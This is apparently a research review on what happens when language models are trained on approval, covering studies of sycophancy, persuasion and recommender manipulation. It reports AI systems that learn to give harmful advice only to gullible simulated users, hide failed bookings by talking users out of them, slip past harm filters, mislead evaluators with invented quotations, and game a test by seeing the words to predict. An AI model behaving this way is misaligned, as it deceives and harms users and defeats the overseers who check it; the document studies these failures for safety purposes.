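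Researchers could change the reward or make complex ideas easier to run. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used this choice to test language models' research judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded from the overall success rate of over 90% that running ideas was no longer a problem, and chose to change the training. GPT-OSS 120B noticed that complex ideas failed more often and chose to improve the software that runs them, which the test counted as the author's choice.

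A search that stored ideas and their results, without training the generator, did better. In each round, a language model either combined ideas that had beaten the standard method or proposed something different from earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy on the maths problem reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. On the text problem, the search cut the time needed to reach a target quality from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the training, which may explain part of the difference. But a search can also keep one excellent idea among many failures, while training on average results pushes a model away from ideas that usually fail.

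Experimental results are also open to reward hacking. Early in development, some ideas changed the text model so it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this. They also warn that an improvement found on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

### When quick approval is enough

Quick approval should track an idea's value when the idea is meant to get an immediate reaction. A joke succeeds if it makes people laugh, and the audience needs no other information to judge it, although likes measure only that audience's taste. Taglines are similar because they have to catch attention in a few seconds, but a tagline that people like may still sell nothing.

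Quick approval is a poor guide when an idea's value depends on something the audience can't yet see. Residents may like a plan for a street party before anyone has checked whether the road can close. Readers may like a false explanation because it is clear and matches what they already believe. The value of a scientific idea may depend on the result of an experiment nobody has run. Ratings from people who attended the party or tried to use the explanation would be more informative, but a model that posts every day would have to wait for them.

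## Does training on approval teach a model to deceive?

Training on approval can teach a model to deceive if the people judging it prefer a false or harmful answer to an honest one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed this with simulated users. The model learned to give its worst advice only to the few users who would reward it. The evidence from real users is weaker. It shows that people often give a thumbs-up to flattery and to answers that confirm what they already think. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which training on a real audience's approval made an honest model lie.

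A model can also make false claims more often for different reasons. For example, a model that posts neighbourhood events might start announcing that the council has approved a street party when it hasn't.

- **Targeting:** the model makes the claim only to readers who are likely to reward it and stays accurate with everyone else.
- **Selection of whatever wins:** a few drafts contained the claim by chance, readers liked those drafts more, and training made such drafts more common for everyone.
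- **Loss of accuracy:** training made the model careless with facts, so false claims appear whether or not anyone likes them.

Selection, targeting and loss of accuracy are all explanations that don't require the model to intend anything. Selection can produce targeting because training reinforces whatever each kind of reader rewarded. Researchers have to compare what the model tells different people to detect targeting, and they need a control model trained on randomly picked drafts to tell selection from loss of accuracy.

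### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation, using about 128,000 opening situations written by another model.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a habit such as gambling | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
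| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to trying it, because the simulated experience was pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

In most conversations, a second copy of Llama 3 played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reply's reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the simulated user had a 60% chance of giving an 8 and a 40% chance of giving a 9, the reply earned 8.4.

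The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired answers to the same message. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. This is the full approval loop, including repeated training on the model's own outputs, but with a simulated audience and no novelty reward.

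Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The starting model rarely behaved this way, and the method had no special way to search for harmful replies, but random variation between replies was enough. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly.

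The simulation rewarded bad behaviour. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who tried something harmful enjoyed it. In the first experiments, the model could exploit every user's ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. A model can be expected to learn what its raters reward, so the more useful finding is that its earlier safety training did little to prevent this.

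### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who ask for help with gambling probably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style conversations with some users who rewarded encouragement and others who rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, which described those in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent.

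Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this.

| What the model does | Rating from 98 ordinary users | Rating from 2 users who can be swayed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages everyone from gambling | 7 | 3 | 6.92 |
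| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the two | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, so training wouldn't teach the model to do that. Encouraging only the two users gives the highest average rating, but by just 0.12 points. A developer watching the average would barely notice the difference, and a random sample of 50 conversations would contain about one with such a user.

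The researchers worried that the word "gullible" was too obvious a clue, so they ran further tests in which half the users could be swayed. In one, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for those who could be swayed and blue for the others. The model learned to use the colour too, and did so faster than with the word "gullible", possibly because the word had made it more careful at first.

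In another test, all the users opened the same way, so the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and in 20% with the others. When the clues are poor, targeting also hurts people who would never have rewarded the bad advice.

The same model gave different advice to almost identical users, which is strong evidence of targeting, at least in simulation. It is much less clear whether the targeting was deliberate. When the researchers gave a trained model a private space to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. It was often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit, and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues suggest that training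 had distorted the reasoning to fit the behaviour it rewarded, much as people find excuses for what they already want to do.

A model that posts ideas in public has fewer chances to tailor deception to particular readers, since everyone sees the same post. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The risk returns if the model replies to individual comments or writes a different version of each idea for each reader.

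### Why safety training and filters fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model learned to give harmful advice in the therapy-style conversations.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none reliably solved the problem.

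The booking conversations show one way a filter can fail. With filtering, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user never learned of the error, and the filter didn't flag the deception, even though Williams and colleagues had included in its instructions that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error was deception.

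The filter was better at spotting harm in the conversations about habits and politics, and the ones it let through were much milder than the model's usual output. But the model trained on them still became harmful. A borderline reply that slightly encourages gambling can pass the filter, earn a high rating and push the model further in the same direction.

Filtering out manipulation is harder than checking a Hacker News title against its story, which is all Corbitt's judge had to do. A manipulation filter has to assess whether advice serves the person receiving it, and discouraging someone from a trip is sometimes good advice.

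Standard tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and one for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the trained model scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests without making their therapy-style advice much safer, which could give developers false confidence.

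### Competing for simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest when nobody sets out to reward dishonesty. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

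GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Some were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read two drafts, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the drafts.

Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the draft that the majority preferred and discarded the other. Text feedback also trained it to predict what the audience members had written about both drafts. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

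The paper's summary pairs each of three gains in popularity with a rise in harmful content. For example, it reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the detailed results show that two of the three pairs combine figures from different training runs.

| Task | Gain in the summary | Rise in harm in the summary | Rise in harm for the model that made the gain |
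|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Misrepresentation 14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | Misrepresentation 5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation 22.3%, populism 12.5% (both Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | Disinformation 26.2%, populism 8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation 188.6%, unsafe encouragement 16.3% (both Qwen, text feedback) | The same |

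The correct pairings still show harm rising with popularity, but the sales result is much less striking. The gains are also measured in wins against the untrained model, not growth in sales or votes. A "6.3% increase" means the trained model won 56.3% of these contests, where an even match would be 50%. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is a real error, but the test would also count a correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss a false story without numbers. The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which need not be false.

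The largest increase, 188.6%, was from 1.66% of Qwen's social media posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country.

| Posts with numbers missing from the source | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
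| Qwen, audience with biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, audience with demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, audience with biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, audience with demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

An untrained model has learned nothing from either audience, so its rate should be about the same in both rows. Llama's untrained rates differ by almost two points, nearly as much as the fall after text feedback in the third row. Much of Llama's apparent improvement could therefore be ordinary variation between batches of posts. Qwen's increase with text feedback is harder to explain this way, because 4.79% is well above both of its untrained rates.

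With both audiences, misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist language rose in every combination of model and method. The other results depended on the audience. With demographic profiles, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement in social media posts fell slightly.

Populist language seems to have risen steadily because simulated voters tended to choose drafts with more of it, and training then made it more common, just as Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions picked up its "Sending Love!" sign-offs. The invented numbers could have the same cause, since a precise figure makes a post more vivid. The simulated audience chose between posts without seeing the source article, so it could not penalize errors. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize made-up claims.

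But loss of accuracy could also explain these results. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, although the model won only 50.08% of its contests and so gained practically nothing from the extra falsehoods. The rise was from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou report no control model trained on randomly chosen drafts. If such a model invented as many numbers, the audience's preferences wouldn't be the cause. The experiment also can't show whether a model targets particular audience members, because the whole audience judged each draft and the majority decided.

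El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and chose the description that made them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation.

If every choice were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 6,400 attempts. But the choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, and one particularly good description could win over many of them, so the result is less certain than that. It suggests that pleasing simulated customers can help a model please real ones. It doesn't show that the real customers preferred the descriptions with false claims, or that they would have preferred the same descriptions after learning which claims were false.

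### Can a model learn to fool its evaluators?

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that standard training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators but not better at their tasks, which were answering questions about long stories and writing computer programs. Nobody had deliberately rewarded deception. Williams and colleagues cited the study as support for their own simulations because it included real people.

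Researchers who later tried to build on the story experiment, with Carroll as an adviser, found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the model could process about 4,000. In most cases, the text before the cutoff didn't contain the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, without any of the story.

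The model therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could usefully improve only how convincing its arguments sounded, which it did partly by inventing quotations.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though training no longer reduced it. The missing text evidently had a large effect on accuracy, but it can't fully explain the original decline.

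The researchers repeated only one version of the story experiment and didn't rerun the tests with people. In the programming experiment, they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model to see whether this changed the result.

Wen and colleagues replied that many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that real evaluators often don't have time to read a whole document. They still think the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

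Their point about evaluators is fair, since people do judge answers they can't check, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should be unable to read the story. A model that learns to argue well without knowing the answer is closer to bluffing than to hiding the truth, so the experiment is weak evidence that standard training with paid raters produces deception. It is still a good example of what can happen when neither the writer nor the judge has the facts. Readers who see only a short post about a research idea are in much the same position as the reward model in the experiment.

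The critics accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in real products, through training on ratings from users rather than paid raters.

### What testers noticed in ChatGPT

The best-documented product case is the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this reward, combined with the update's other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

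Adding a new reward can lead a model to favor flattery over candor even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average, the flattering answer wins once users' ratings count for more than a third of it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's published accounts don't give the real weights.

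OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

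Later reporting suggests that the warning was more definite. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times, four employees said that users preferred the responses from the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and employees set up a channel to discuss the problem. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, managers approved the release to prioritize engagement.

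The thumbs-up reward can't be the only cause of ChatGPT's flattery. The same investigation, in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that the company's leaders received a wave of strange emails in March, a month before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The Decoder adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had its own problems with sycophancy. However, earlier versions may also have learned from thumbs-up ratings in some form, since OpenAI's first statement describes these ratings as part of how it teaches its models.

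The explanation that fits this case best is that training reinforced whatever won approval. Users liked agreement, and training probably made it more common. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, which could be a way for a model to target particular users, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general. OpenAI also didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

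More evidence may emerge from the courts or from state investigations. On June 12, 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention, and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real users' ratings on a much larger scale. They looked for "potentially disempowering" conversations with Anthropic's Claude, meaning those that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

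Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships. Even a rare problem affects many people when a chatbot has millions of conversations a day.

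The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This held across different subjects, so more generous ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

Users gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had actually made a judgment or taken an action that wasn't their own. This is partly due to how the measure was defined, because one of the main signs was that the user expressed regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations better than average.

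These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody saw a more careful alternative, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. When Claude led a user to a false belief, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with something the user already thought. It rarely made things up, so "deceive" doesn't describe most of what it did. Anthropic stresses that users typically asked for these answers and accepted them with little resistance.

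Still, a model trained directly on such ratings would probably learn to agree more. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude has the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to confirm a doubtful belief, that were designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose the best.

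Choosing from more replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it also means the reward model did little to correct the problem, even though it was partly meant to reward honesty.

Asking people to rate an answer after they have acted on it would catch some of the messages they regret sending. It would help less with false beliefs, because the people who had apparently acted on those were still pleased with the conversation.

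## Can the model change what its audience believes and likes?

An AI model can change what people believe by arguing with them, though most of the change fades within months. Whether a model can change what people like is much less certain. Theory and simulations explain why training on approval could reward a model for doing so. One field experiment on X found that a feed shifted users' political opinions, while earlier experiments on other platforms found no shift. None of these studies followed an audience while a model was repeatedly trained on that audience's reactions.

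### How far AI moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion 8.3 points further than in a control group. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved it 10.6 points.

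One part of this work resembles the approval loop. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sent the one predicted to move the person most. This differs from the approval loop because the reward was a change of mind instead of a like, and the chatbot itself didn't learn from that reward.

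This selection added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for selection to help much. If so, a diversity reward could make selection more powerful by giving the reward model more varied drafts to choose from.

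Other methods had little effect. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, which could be chance. Giving a model personal details about the user added 0.4 points. This small average effect doesn't contradict the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation, where different users rewarded opposite advice.

Software rated 81% of the models' 466,769 factual claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the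 reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and a model that has to keep producing claims may run short of true ones. A reward for changing minds could therefore make falsehoods more common even if they don't persuade anyone.

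### Experts, petitions and elections

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap without closing it.

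The people being persuaded were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An audience like this can't be relied on to withhold approval from a false post.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

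Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

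Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Liking something is an action, as signing is, so likes may also come mostly from people who already agree. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, a model trained on likes would learn to rouse people who already agree with it more than to convert anyone.

Chatbots can also shift voting intentions. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

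### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without their consent. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. A delta therefore signals both approval and a change of mind.

The researchers ran AI-powered accounts on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before an account published it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

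| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

The model trained on comments this audience had approved of did worst of the three AI versions. It may have learned the habits of human commenters along with whatever had made some of them persuasive. But it was also built on GPT-4o alone, while the other two versions drew on three different models, so the training may not explain the gap. The model was trained to imitate successful comments, a method that had also failed to make Llama more persuasive. Reinforcement learning on deltas might have done better.

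The comparison with ordinary users is shaky. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478. The forum also attracts people who want their views challenged, so a delta there doesn't show that the same comment would persuade someone who came across it elsewhere. The test didn't measure how the comments affected the many people who read without replying.

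Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment. For the personalized version, another model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports criticism over the lack of informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the experiment's accounts posted 1,783 comments.

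### From conversations to short posts

A model that posts one idea a day has much less chance to argue than these chatbots did. But in the 2025 experiments, reading a single 200-word message had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. The message moved opinion by about 7 points, and the conversation moved it by 3 to 3.6 points more.

AI is less persuasive when its messages are shorter. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to human speed and length, so that it took about 92 seconds to reply and wrote 55 words per message instead of 294. The limit cut its effect by 4.2 points and left it level with the coached debaters. It still sent about six messages per conversation, or some 350 words, containing around 12 factual claims, whereas a single 55-word post would have room for about two.

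The bigger difference is attention, since these participants were taking a paid survey and had a reason to read to the end, while someone scrolling through a feed may give a post a second or two. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more. A model trained on approval may reach more people, because platforms show popular posts more widely.

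The experiments also provide little evidence about repeated exposure. Most of them measured one conversation, whereas a neighbourhood might read the model's posts every day for a year. Small effects might add up, or they might fade between posts while people learn to ignore the account. In every experiment, the researchers also told the model what to argue for. A model trained on likes isn't assigned a position, so any change in its audience's beliefs would be a side effect of posting what gets likes, unless the change itself led to more likes.

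### When changing the audience pays

Changing what its audience believes and likes could increase the model's reward, because some audiences are easier to please than others. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the training method can't find it. The incentive still exists, though, and a seemingly harmless change to the method can reveal it.

They demonstrated this with a game in which a model decides each round whether to invest. Investing subtracts half a point now and adds one point in the next round. The game also deducts half a point every round, so a model that always invests averages 0 points a round, and one that never invests averages −0.5. The researchers trained the model to care only about the current round, in which investing always lowers the score. With ordinary training, it almost never invested.

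They then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a model side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and slightly alters every copy's training settings. With large populations, the copies often learned to invest, though none of them needed to plan ahead. A copy that happened to invest got the benefit a round later, so it scored well at selection and was duplicated.

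A company could create the same pressure by giving several versions of a model separate audiences and keeping whichever has the most likes after a month. Even if each version learned only from immediate reactions, the monthly comparison would favour one that had made its audience easier to please. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but it has the same structure as their game.

They also built a simulated news site where reading an article always increased interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the site less. Some drift was therefore inevitable. Models trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but they also made readers' interests change faster and further. At any given accuracy above 60%, they caused more drift than models trained the ordinary way. Moving the models between separate audiences, so that no model benefited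 from the later effects of its own actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not on the news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined recommenders that plan ahead. They define user tampering as changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. To identify it, they compare the recommendations a system learned to make with those it would have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two differ, the system is exploiting user tampering.

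In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Based on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, the simulation raised the user's interest in their own side each time they saw an article from the other side.

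Tampering with a user's tastes can get the recommender more clicks. If it shows this user 30 left-wing articles and their tastes don't change, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that showing ten right-wing articles first (an invented figure) would raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. The recommender could then expect 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

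The trained recommender found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing articles in the second half, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It had no way to polarize the centrist user, so it showed them centrist articles.

A much simpler recommender, which picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Tampering therefore added little reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tampering, because the simple recommender also polarized users a little by accident when its random picks came from the other side.

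The researchers built a polarizing effect into the simulation, which had five kinds of user in training. The simulation shows that a system that looks ahead can find and use such an effect, but it can't show how strongly real readers react.

### Whose preferences should count?

If a system can change what people want, its designers have to decide whether to satisfy the original wants or the new ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. When he sees them, he rates the first at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total is +100 after three rounds and +1,800 after 20. A system designed to maximize this total will convert him if it plans more than two rounds ahead, even though the original Bob would have objected.

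Likes and clicks are reactions of this kind. Carroll and colleagues compared them with seven other ways to score the system and found a serious flaw in each.

| Whose judgment sets the reward | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn them into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | A successfully manipulated person approves of everything that came before |
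| The person's at the start | The system holds them to old wishes, even mistaken ones |
| What the person would have thought without the system | The system can't help them develop better preferences, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences alone | There may be almost nothing the system is allowed to do |
| The person's immediate reaction, ignoring later ones | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan useful things |
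| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person might have, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Sticking to people's original preferences, an obvious remedy, can backfire. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Updating the reward model regularly doesn't necessarily help, because Bob will just repeat that he wants conspiracy theories. An approval loop that retrains on fresh likes has the same problem.

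Following a person's original preferences can also mean making a change that the person comes to regret. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that followed this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to hate it.

Better mathematics wouldn't determine whether a system's influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story. If the example involved chess lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a resident dreaded them at first but later loved them, many people would be glad that the system had persisted. The rewards don't distinguish an acquired taste from manipulation, so someone has to make that judgment. The researchers are still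 cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Drift without planning

A novelty reward can move an audience's taste even if the system never looks beyond the current round. Imagine placing every possible event on a line, with the street's present taste at 0. An event at a distance d from that taste earns a novelty reward of λd but loses d² in approval, so residents tolerate small surprises better than large ones. Each round the system picks the d that maximizes

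λd − d²

The slope of this expression is λ − 2d, which reaches zero at d = λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best gap is 0.2, which adds 0.08 for novelty and subtracts 0.04 for lost approval. Residents then get a little more used to that sort of event, and their taste moves towards it by α × d. With α = 0.25, taste moves by 0.05 a round, or 1.0 in 20 rounds.

In the table below, an event that matches a taste perfectly gets an approval of 1.

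| Round | Taste before | Event | Taste after | Approval now | Approval by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.32 |

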